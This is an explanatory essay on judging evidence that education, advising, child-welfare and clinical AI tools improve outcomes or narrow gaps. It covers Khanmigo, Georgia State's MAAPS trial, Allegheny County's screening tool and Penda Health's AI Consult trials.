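Zearn's definition of a heavy user may have contributed to the pattern. In the Texas schools that Pane and colleagues studied, weaker and stronger pupils spent similar amounts of time on Zearn, but the weaker pupils finished fewer lessons. A threshold of three lessons a week therefore selects stronger pupils even if everyone spends the same amount of time.

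Khan Academy's heavy users were slightly more likely than average to attend a high-poverty school, so advantaged students don't always use these programs most. Holt notes this exception in an article whose subtitle refers to "the kids who need it least".

### Testing the usage comparisons

Pane and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested Zearn in a randomised trial, which they designed with Zearn and ran independently with a federal grant. They assigned 64 schools in a Texas district to use Zearn for two years or to carry on as usual. Of the 10,577 pupils in the main sample, 83% were economically disadvantaged. Pupils in the Zearn schools ended up 0.07 SD ahead on the state maths test, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zearn's own comparisons of heavy and light users had produced estimates of 0.27 SD in Washington, 0.33 in Texas and 0.40 in Nebraska.

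Part of this difference arises because the trial's average includes pupils who did few lessons, and because the schools without Zearn used other maths software. But half of the pupils in the Zearn schools met the target of 90 lessons in the second year. If all of the benefit had gone to them, their gain would be twice 0.07, or 0.14, which is about half of the lowest of Zearn's three figures. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from Zearn, but it suggests that the heavy users in the other studies would have done well anyway.

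Khan Academy described its first usage study as "only weak causal evidence" and went on to compare 102,446 pupils with themselves a year earlier. Pupils who increased their use tended to increase their growth too. Comparing pupils with themselves controls for traits that stay the same, such as a lasting interest in maths, but a pupil who becomes keener this year may both practise more and learn more.

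*Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, a post by Yamkovenko, Khan Academy's head of efficacy research, describes a later study with researchers at Stanford and the University of Toronto. The team replaced each pupil's own minutes with the average minutes of the rest of the class. This measure hardly depends on the pupil's own enthusiasm and mostly reflects decisions by teachers and schools. The team found no corresponding change in reading scores, which is reassuring. A teacher could still schedule more practice and improve maths lessons in some other way in the same year, though the researchers argue that school policies caused most of the changes in use.

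### The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. In these schools, pupils below grade level in maths attend daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes in small groups. The researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades in each school to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which they set up to coach pupils without giving them the answers. The other grades continued with their usual sessions, which already included other maths software in 14 of the 18 schools.

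The study is a cluster-randomised trial of 28 grades with Khanmigo and 25 without. About 2,500 pupils contributed 6,902 pairs of test scores, each pair from the start and end of a term. About two-thirds of the pupils qualified for free or reduced-price meals and nearly half were Black. Funding came from the Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. Khan Academy supplied usage data and guidance on the platform but did not fund or design the study.

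Pupils in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for an average of 30 minutes a week, a level that only 4.7% of pupils had reached in Khan Academy's own study. They presumably practised this much mainly because they did it in a compulsory, supervised session.

Use of the AI tutor, Khanmigo, was much lower. Of the 563 pupils with detailed records in the second year, 96% sent it at least one message, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and only one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, had already told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students.

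The main result is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to the program whether or not they used it. The table gives it in standard deviations of maths scores among all pupils in the study schools. The last two columns cover pupils who were still attending the remedial sessions.

| School year | Effect on everyone assigned | Average share taking part | Implied effect on participants |
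|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 0.020 | 84% | 0.024 |
| 2025–26 | 0.084 | 61% | 0.142 |
| Both years | 0.062 | 72% | 0.089 |

An effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 52nd or 53rd percentile. Only the second-year effect, of the three, is statistically significant at the 5% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from barely above zero to about 0.16 SD. The difference between the two years could be due to chance.

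Every pupil in the trial was in remedial maths, and they started a term about two-thirds of an SD below the average for their grade. If the program did not affect pupils outside the sessions, a gain of 0.06 SD would close about a tenth of that gap in a year, compared with the usual sessions. The trial provides much less information about gaps by race or income. Oreopoulos and Low found only small and statistically insignificant differences in the effect between groups, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out any but large differences.

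Khan Academy uses scores from the outcome test to choose each pupil's exercises, so the practice may suit that test unusually well. The researchers had also registered Tennessee's state test as an equally important outcome, but its results were not ready when they published in August 2026.

It isn't clear that AI had much to do with the gains. Assignment changed the practice and the tutor together, so the trial can't separate their effects. But the gain was about 0.007 SD per hour of practice, close to what the study that used classmates' minutes had found for Khan Academy without AI (0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms where practice was most productive). Among pupils in the chosen grades, those who mastered more skills improved more, but those who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve further once the researchers took skills into account. This last comparison is between heavier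 and lighter users, who may differ in other ways. Still, Oreopoulos and Low are probably right to attribute most of the gain to structured practice, since pupils rarely talked to the tutor.

### Why Khan Academy's founder prefers 0.14

Pupils left the remedial sessions once they had caught up, and by spring 2026 about two in five no longer attended. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis. If the program helps pupils catch up, those it helped most will leave the sessions in the Khanmigo grades, so an analysis of only the pupils who stay would compare its slowest learners with a more typical group from the other grades. There was evidence of this among pupils still in the sessions, where those in the Khanmigo grades had significantly lower starting scores than those in the other grades.

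Keeping everyone makes the comparison fair but dilutes the effect, because some of the pupils counted were no longer getting the program. To estimate the effect on participants, write E for that effect and assume that the program did nothing for pupils during the time they spent outside the sessions. In the second year, 61% of pupils' time in the study was spent in the sessions, so

0.084 = 0.61 × E + 0.39 × 0, and E = 0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14.

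The assumption of zero benefit for pupils who had left may be wrong. If they kept a benefit of 0.05 SD from their earlier practice, E would be (0.084 − 0.39 × 0.05) / 0.61, or about 0.11. The researchers therefore call the scaled figure an upper bound if the benefits last after pupils leave.

Scaling up in this way is much safer than comparing heavy users with light ones, because it starts from a comparison between randomly selected grades. However, it adds no new evidence. The margin of error grows in proportion to the estimate, so the interval around 0.14 runs from about zero to 0.27.

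In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan said of the 0.14, "That's the number I want to anchor on." One of his reasons is that the average includes pupils who had already graduated from the sessions, so it understates what the program does for those still in it. That is a fair point for a parent or teacher who wants to know what a full year of participation would do for one child. He also correctly points out that the other grades mostly used rival software, so the gain is on top of what those products achieve, but this applies equally to the 0.06.

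Khan says the 0.14 comes from isolating the pupils who stayed in the sessions for the entire second year. The researchers did not isolate those pupils, and their paper explains why doing so would be misleading. The 0.14 is also from the better of the two years, and the equivalent figure for both years is 0.09.

A district deciding whether to buy the program has good reason to prefer the smaller figures. The intention-to-treat effect already accounts for the pupils who would leave or skip sessions if the district assigned the program to a whole group. A small effect could still be worth paying for, since the licence costs about $15 per pupil per year.

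### What usage records are good for

Usage records are often the best evidence of whom a tool fails to reach, though they are poor evidence of how much it helps. Test scores alone can't show whether a tutor taught badly or pupils never opened it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI literacy tutor for elementary schools. Nearly half of the children assigned to use it on their own never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. According to LA School Report, they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. With so little use, disappointing test results would be weak evidence about the software's quality.

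Records can also show where people drop out. *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* (Oreopoulos, Dong and Low, 2026) studied free online tutoring at home for struggling pupils in Toronto. In the first year, only 45% of the pupils offered tutoring attended even one session. Families had to fill in a form, create an account on another website and book the sessions themselves. That share rose to 83% when the researchers cut these steps to a single form and arranged a regular weekly time, although in a typical week only about two-fifths of those who had started turned up.

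Pupils who use a tool less don't always lack motivation. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) studied government boarding schools in India that already had Khan Academy. Randomly chosen schools got a staff member whose only job was to make sure the practice sessions happened. Use rose from 7 minutes a week to 47, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation. Agarwal works for Khan Academy, but because the schools were chosen at random, keener pupils or better schools are an unlikely explanation for the gains.

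Usage time alone can make a tool look more successful with an underserved group than it was. In the data of Grimaldi and colleagues, pupils in districts with many English learners were far more likely than average to be heavy users, but they advanced by only 5.3 skills per hour of practice, against 8.9 in districts with few English learners, and the estimated benefit was smaller. The software could switch to other languages, yet 99.7% of the use in districts with many English learners was in English. The researchers suggest that pupils may not have known about the option or may have been told not to use it.

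## Before-and-after records in public services

A university or county that introduces a system for everybody at once has no untreated sites to compare itself with, so it often compares itself with its own past. Suppose that in 2012, when a university bought software that predicts which students will drop out, its graduation rate was 10 percentage points lower for Black students than for white students, and that by 2018 the gap was 4 points. If the university credits the software with the 6-point reduction, it assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed at 10 points, and so it also credits the software with the effects of anything else that changed the gap in those six years.

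### What else can move a trend line

Other reforms made at the same time are probably the most common problem in before-and-after comparisons. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that institutions often introduce predictive systems alongside other policy changes, which makes the systems' own effect hard to isolate. An institution that worries enough about a gap to buy software will probably also hire staff and change its rules.

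The people in the records can also change. Suppose half of a university's Black students arrive with strong school grades and graduate at a rate of 70%, while the other half arrive with weak grades and graduate at a rate of 40%. Their overall rate is 55%. If the university becomes more selective and the share with strong grades grows to four-fifths, the overall rate rises to 64%, although no student's chances have improved.

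Regression to the mean is harder to spot. It is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose the true gap between Black and white students is always 10 points at each of 100 universities. Each class has about 300 Black and 300 white students, so chance alone makes the measured gap vary from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. In any one year, about 16 of the universities will measure a gap of 14 points or more, and their average will be about 16 points. If those universities respond by buying software that has no effect, their average gap the next year will be about 10 points. They could truthfully report that the gap shrank by 6 points after they introduced the software. The gaps at the other 84 universities would grow by about a point on average, but those universities didn't buy the software, so they would have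 no before-and-after result to report.

Averaging several years before the change mostly removes this error. A long series also shows whether the gap was already shrinking.

### Georgia State's graduation rates

Georgia State University, a large public university in Atlanta, is probably the best-known institution credited with closing racial gaps through predictive analytics. By its own figures, its six-year graduation rate rose from 32% in 2003 to 54% in 2014. It has since reported that its Black, Hispanic and low-income students graduate at or above the overall rate. In 2012 it began using a system that checks undergraduates' records for warning signs, such as a poor grade in a course that matters for their degree, and alerts an adviser.

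These dates don't fit well with the software having caused the rise. The 2014 graduation rate describes students who enrolled in 2008 and had already spent four years at the university when the alerts began. The whole rise from 32% to 54% therefore happened among students who had the system for two years at most. The first class to have it for all six years enrolled in 2012 and finished in 2018.

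The university also made many other changes during this period. It hired about 40 more advisers, gave small grants to students who were about to lose their places over unpaid fees, grouped first-year students to take classes together, redesigned its maths courses and ran a summer programme for new students at risk of failing. The other two explanations are weaker here. The student body became poorer over the period, which would normally lower graduation rates, and a 22-point rise over 11 years is too large to be regression to the mean.

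Even a perfect record of dates couldn't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the new advisers, because someone still has to talk to the students the algorithm picks out and decide what to suggest. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines this step at Georgia State.

### A trial at 11 universities

Georgia State's gains led to a randomised trial called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). The US Department of Education gave the main grant to Georgia State, and Timothy Renick of Georgia State led the project. Ithaka S+R, a non-profit research organisation, was the independent evaluator. It randomised 10,946 students starting at 11 large public universities in 2016 who had low incomes, were the first in their families to go to college, or both. Half were to get an extra adviser, who usually had no more than 150 students. These advisers made degree plans with students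 and contacted them when something went wrong, prompted partly by an analytics system. The other half got only their university's ordinary advising.

*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports six-year graduation rates for 10,037 of these students, counting degrees earned at other universities.

| Students | Ordinary advising | With MAAPS | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
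| All 11 universities | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Georgia State | 61% | 68% | +7 |
| Georgia State, Black | 55% | 70% | +15 |
| Georgia State, not Black | 68% | 69% | +1 |

The programme had no overall effect, but at Georgia State it raised graduation, and almost all of the gain went to Black students. The graduation gap between Black and other students was 13 points with ordinary advising and disappeared with MAAPS. This is direct evidence that the programme narrowed the gap, because the researchers assigned students at random and estimated both T_D and T_A. But the sample was small, with 418 Black and 520 other students, so the margin of error on the 14-point change in the gap is about 12 points either way.

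Multiple testing is another problem. Rossman and colleagues examined two outcomes at each of 11 universities and called a result significant if its p-value was below 0.10. If the programme had no effect anywhere, about 2 of those 22 tests would still come out significant on average, and two did. Graduation rose at Georgia State, and persistence, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled, fell by 5 points at the University of California, Riverside. Anyone who dismisses the Riverside result as chance needs a reason not to dismiss the Georgia State result too.

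Georgia State developed the approach and ran the programme the longest, so it was the most likely place to see an effect. Its result is also statistically stronger than Riverside's (p = 0.018 against 0.060). The result for Black students is stronger still (p = 0.002 after correcting for the number of subgroups). But the evaluators followed up that subgroup because they had already seen effects in it after four years, and the six-year result comes from the same students, so it isn't an independent finding.

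Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* also reports an 8-point difference between the effect at Georgia State and the effect elsewhere, with a standard error of less than one point. That precision is implausible because, with 964 students at Georgia State, chance alone gives the effect there a standard error of about 3 points.

If the difference is real, it needs explaining. Ithaka S+R thinks the other ten universities probably saw no benefit because they stopped after three years, some never offered every part of the programme, and the pandemic disrupted advising. Georgia State continued into the sixth year, according to the evaluators' summary, although another passage gives spring 2020 as the end date there. The length of the programme can't be the whole explanation, because Black students at Georgia State were already doing better after four years, when the programme had run there only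 one year longer than elsewhere.

The evaluators also suggest that Black students at Georgia State benefited because they got more advising. They had 23.3 logged interactions over four years, compared with 21.2 for other students. Ten per cent more contact seems too little to explain a gain of 15 points compared with 1. Georgia State's advantage over the other universities may have been its years of practice in acting on alerts, but the trial can't test this.

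The trial also provides little evidence on whether predictive analytics closed Georgia State's gap. The university had used its alerts for undergraduates generally since 2012, so the students with ordinary advising presumably had them too, and the trial measured only the effect of extra advising. Among the students with ordinary advising, Black students were 13 percentage points less likely to graduate than others. This is compatible with the university's own figures, because the trial left out better-off students and counted degrees from other institutions. But it suggests that the alerts and ordinary advising had not removed the racial gap among poorer and first-generation students.

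Renick (2023) accurately presented the gains of 7 and 15 points as the trial's impacts at Georgia State. Liu and colleagues also cite the 7 points, in a sentence that omits the other ten universities. Those ten are probably a better guide for a university thinking of copying the programme, and the average effect on graduation there was a decrease of about one point. The programme has ended at all 11 universities. Georgia State has set up a National Institute for Student Success, which advises other colleges on using its methods.

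### A risk score for reports of child neglect

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, receives thousands of reports of suspected child maltreatment a year. State law requires an investigation of every report that meets its definition of abuse. County staff decide whether to investigate the rest, which are mostly reports of neglect. Investigations can protect children, but they are also intrusive, and Black families face them more often. Since August 2016, staff have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses county records to predict how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. It gives a score from 1 to 20. If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk warning, and staff must investigate unless a supervisor decides otherwise.

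*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 of these discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points (about 31%) smaller. In the raw figures, the share of reports investigated fell by 4.0 points for Black children and 0.7 points for white children. Among reports with similar risk scores and other characteristics, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and shrank by 3.1 points afterwards.

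This design is much better than a single trend line. Rittenhouse and colleagues had more than six years of data from before the tool. They adjusted for the kinds of allegation because the opioid crisis had mainly affected white communities and a 2014 amendment to state law had widened the duty to report. They knew of no other change to the county's screening process at the time. The gap fell most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 points, or 65%. An unrelated reform would have had to act mainly on those families to produce this pattern.

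The timing is less convincing evidence that the tool narrowed the gap. The yearly figures show a sharp drop in the gap in 2016 and then a rebound, although the drop lasted among high-risk reports. The tool was running for only five months of 2016, and the gap was already unusually small between April and June, just before the launch. Compared with that quarter, later quarters seem to show no effect. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the small gap to noise and found no consistent trend before the launch. That is a reasonable explanation, but the size of the effect still depends on which earlier period is used for comparison.

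For removals from home, the study could use difference-in-differences. The comparison group was the reports that staff are always legally required to investigate. The gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or about half, but the 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

The default rule also makes it harder to credit AI with the narrowing. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the rule drove much of it, and the score alone might have done less.

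Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein disclose in the paper that they built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data consulting company. An earlier evaluation by two Stanford researchers, which the county commissioned, covered only 17 months with the tool. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises it as finding smaller racial disparities in who was investigated but possibly larger ones in accuracy. Child Welfare Monitor's commentary *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) instead quotes the evaluators as finding no "large or consistent" differences between racial groups.

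### Before the tool, or the tool without workers

Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the county had let the same tool's score decide. They took the children whom staff had discretion over between August 2016 and 2018 and assumed that those with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. The gap between Black and white children would then have been 20 points, compared with 9 in the decisions workers made with the tool. Cheng and colleagues concluded that workers had reduced the disparity in the algorithm, and their interviews suggested that workers did this by looking at the whole situation and adjusting for what they saw as the score's limitations.

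The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as identification numbers that covered more than one child, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used it to repeat the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the gap in investigation rates from each analysis, in percentage points. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports, while the other two analyses counted children.

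| Analysis | Before the tool | Scores alone | Workers with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 | 20.0 | 9.0 |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 7.8 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | not estimated | 7.6 |

Comparing the last column with "Scores alone" suggests that the algorithm is biased and that people protect Black families from it. The comparison with "Before the tool" suggests that the algorithm made people's decisions a little more equal. Both conclusions can be true. The first comparison matters to a county that is thinking of removing the workers. A claim that introducing the tool reduced a disparity has to rest on the second, because the county's alternative to the tool was workers without it.

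Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with scores alone purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide by itself. The result also depends on the cutoff. In the corrected data, investigating everyone who scored 15 or more would have covered about 59% of the Black and white children, while workers investigated about 47%. A stricter cutoff that matched the workers' total would give a different gap. The result is still a useful warning for agencies that might later cut staff and rely on the score.

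The before-and-after comparison is also sensitive to the data used. The gap falls after the tool in all three analyses, by 2.3 points in the first row, 0.7 in the second and 3.3 in the third. Correcting the data removed most of the improvement in the Cheng team's figures, along with an apparent rise of about 10 points in the overall share of children investigated. Stapleton and colleagues say they did not highlight the before-and-after figures in their original paper because of possible confounding. The analyses also cover different years, and the longer series from Rittenhouse and colleagues is probably more reliable for this comparison.

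### Randomised trials of similar scores

Two Colorado counties have tested risk scores from the same group of developers in randomised trials. Douglas County introduced its version in February 2019 as a year-long trial, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics. The trial randomised which teams of workers could see the score on a given day. A family reported more than once could therefore fall into both groups, which makes the comparison less clear, and the pandemic disrupted the trial. The trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes.

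Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, offer a likely reason for such modest effects. They had no part in developing the tool. They transcribed recordings of team meetings that covered 207 reports, some with the score and some without, and found only two cases in which workers changed a decision in response to a high score. Workers ignored middling scores and explained away scores that contradicted their own view, often because the model relied on a family's past and did not take in information about the new allegation. A before-and-after study in such a county could still find a large change in the gap, but it would be hard to believe that the score had caused it.

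The second trial, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), is larger and more informative. It studied 4,681 children in another Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial randomly assigned whether the team could see a family's score, and the family kept that assignment if it was reported again. The main outcome came from hospital records, which child protection staff do not control. Children whose families had a visible score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% fewer to 2% more. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant at the 5% level.

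The evidence that the score narrowed gaps between groups is weaker. Black, Hispanic and low-income children, and girls, had more of these hospital visits than other children when workers couldn't see the score. When workers could see it, the estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. The abstract still describes the benefits as greatest among disadvantaged groups. Earlier versions reported a highly significant joint test, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to an error in how a statistics program handled the calculation.

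The paper also reports that workers without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-scoring Black child than a low-scoring child of another race, and that this gap almost vanished when workers could see the score. That effect is very large, though the trial had only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have as few as 23. The trial could still show that the score itself caused a change, which no record from Allegheny County can do. But it tested a score without a default rule, so it can't confirm that Allegheny's rule works.

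In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) found that after counties adopted algorithmic risk scoring tools, confirmed maltreatment cases fell among Black and Hispanic children but rose among poor children generally. Overall, cases fell by only about 1% in data from 121 counties. The tools could therefore seem to narrow a gap by race while widening one by income.

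### What has happened to the tools since

An Associated Press investigation raised concerns that Allegheny's tool and similar ones might reinforce racial disparities. Oregon stopped using its algorithm after concerns about its effect on Black families, and California dropped plans for one partly because of the same concerns. The second Colorado county instead made the score available for every family when its trial ended.

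Allegheny County kept its tool but changed it several times. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, as its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). In November 2018 the county also stopped using public assistance records as an input and began using birth records. The third version went live in July 2019, and Rittenhouse and colleagues describe it as the most recent. Their data end that September, so nearly all the evidence that the tool narrowed a racial gap comes from versions the county has since replaced.

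## Randomised trials and what they measure

Randomisation deals with the confounding that weakens comparisons of sites, users and years, but it doesn't help researchers choose what to measure. A trial can use a process measure, which is a step in a service, such as a completed referral or a well-kept record, or a final outcome, which is the result people want from the service, such as health or learning. Two randomised studies of one AI tool in the same Kenyan clinics had very different headline results, mainly because they used different kinds of primary outcome.

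### One tool, tested twice

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly in low- and middle-income areas. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most patients. In 2025 Penda gave some clinical officers AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the electronic record as the clinician fills it in but leaves every decision to the clinician. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up, which the clinician has to acknowledge, for a serious one.

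Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report the first study, which ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to get the tool. The 57 clinicians with it and the 49 without it handled about 39,600 visits. (The paper's headline total of 39,849 seems to be a slip, since its two groups add up to 39,579.)

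A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then read the records of 5,666 visits and scored the care on five-point scales. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March, after a month for clinicians to get used to the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

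Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits and got answers from fewer than four in ten. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain that difference.

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the records. Its announcement, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), puts the fall in errors in its subtitle and states plainly further down that the difference in patients' answers was not significant.

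The second study began four days after the first ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and gave 52 of them the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with about 1% of them. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted.

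Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio divides the odds of failure with the tool by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 favours the tool. For events this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the failure rates.

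### Why the raw and adjusted results point different ways

Two accounts of this trial could leave readers with opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw treatment failure rates, 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. An NPR story, Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which appears only after adjustment and was not statistically significant.

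The most likely reason is that the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The trial randomised clinicians across the network, and by chance the tool's users were concentrated at some clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If failure is more common at some clinics than at others, the raw rates partly reflect which clinics the patients attended. The invented example below shows how such an imbalance can reverse a result.

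| | With AI: failures / patients | Without AI: failures / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 / 800 (3.0%) | 12 / 300 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 / 200 (1.5%) | 14 / 700 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 27 / 1,000 (2.7%) | 26 / 1,000 (2.6%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because most patients in the AI group come from the clinic with sicker people. The Kenyan trial's main analysis adjusts for differences between clinics and between individual clinicians, so it comes closer to comparing patients within the same clinic and is a better guide than the unadjusted result.

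The estimate is still fragile, because 196 failures among 103 clinicians, or about two each, are too few to show much about how clinicians differ. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### What the interval excludes

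If treatment fails in 2.0% of patients without the tool, an odds ratio between 0.55 and 1.08 corresponds to a failure rate between about 1.1% and 2.2% with it. The trial therefore makes a large harm or a halving of treatment failure unlikely, although a second analysis in the paper has an interval from 0.50 to 1.12, with a halving at its edge. The results are compatible with a reduction of a quarter or with no effect.

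The researchers calculated that about 9,000 patients would give the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if treatment failures really fell by half, from 2% to 1%. The first study's results suggest that a fall this large was unlikely. Even if every treatment failure were due to a treatment error, a 13% fall in errors would cut failures by only about 13%.

Under the trial's own assumptions about clustering and loss to follow-up, detecting a true 23% reduction would take roughly 45,000 patients, and detecting a 13% reduction would take roughly 140,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Agweyu and colleagues mention needing more than 100,000 patients in connection with even rarer events, such as hospitalisation and death, which affected 31 people in the whole trial.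 They decided not to extend the trial because of the cost and practical difficulty.

A benefit too small for this trial to confirm could still be worth having. The model cost about four cents per patient. If the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, the researchers' central estimate, the model would cost about $8 per failure prevented, not counting staff time and software.

### Where the two studies differ

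Both the company's study and the second study assigned clinicians at random, and their findings are similar wherever they measured similar things, so the second is not a proper trial correcting a weaker one.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians randomised | 106, within each of 15 clinics | 103, across 16 clinics |
| Main outcome | Errors, as rated from records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
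| Recorded care with the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan about 1.7 times as high |
| Patients' results, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better (not significant) | 2.2% and 2.0% had treatment failure, adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (not significant) |
| Patients followed up | About 39% | About 99% |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

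The headlines differ because the first study's main outcome was a process measure, while the second's was close to a final outcome. The first study randomised more carefully in one respect. It split the clinicians within each clinic, which made it less exposed to the imbalance that complicates the second.

The second study followed up patients much better than the first and did not add the first study's incentives for using the tool. During the main period of the first study, Penda coached clinicians who had the tool, appointed colleagues as champions and told each clinician how they ranked at resolving red alerts. In the month before the coaching began, clinicians using the tool made only 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, and neither reduction was distinguishable from zero. The better-known reductions of 16% and 13% are therefore for the tool plus coaching.

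The second study may also have underestimated the tool's benefit because it followed the first. Many of the 103 clinicians had presumably just taken part in the first study, and randomisation would have put about half of the tool's earlier users in the second study's control group. Korom and colleagues found that, over time, users triggered fewer red alerts even on their first attempt at a record, which suggests that they were learning from the tool. If that learning lasted, the control group included many clinicians who were still benefiting from having used it.

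### From better records to healthier patients

The physicians in both studies judged care from what clinicians wrote down, and AI Consult works by prompting clinicians to write more down. By the end of the first study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. A longer note may mean that the clinician examined the patient more thoroughly, or only that the clinician typed more. Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the records. The ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this gap may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it, because a language model was also checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

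In a study in Nigeria, the measured effect of AI help on the same patients and care plans depended on how it was assessed. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers two outpatient clinics where health workers wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes, without knowing which plans had AI help, preferred the assisted ones. But physicians at the clinics who saw the patients themselves found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly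 more disease.

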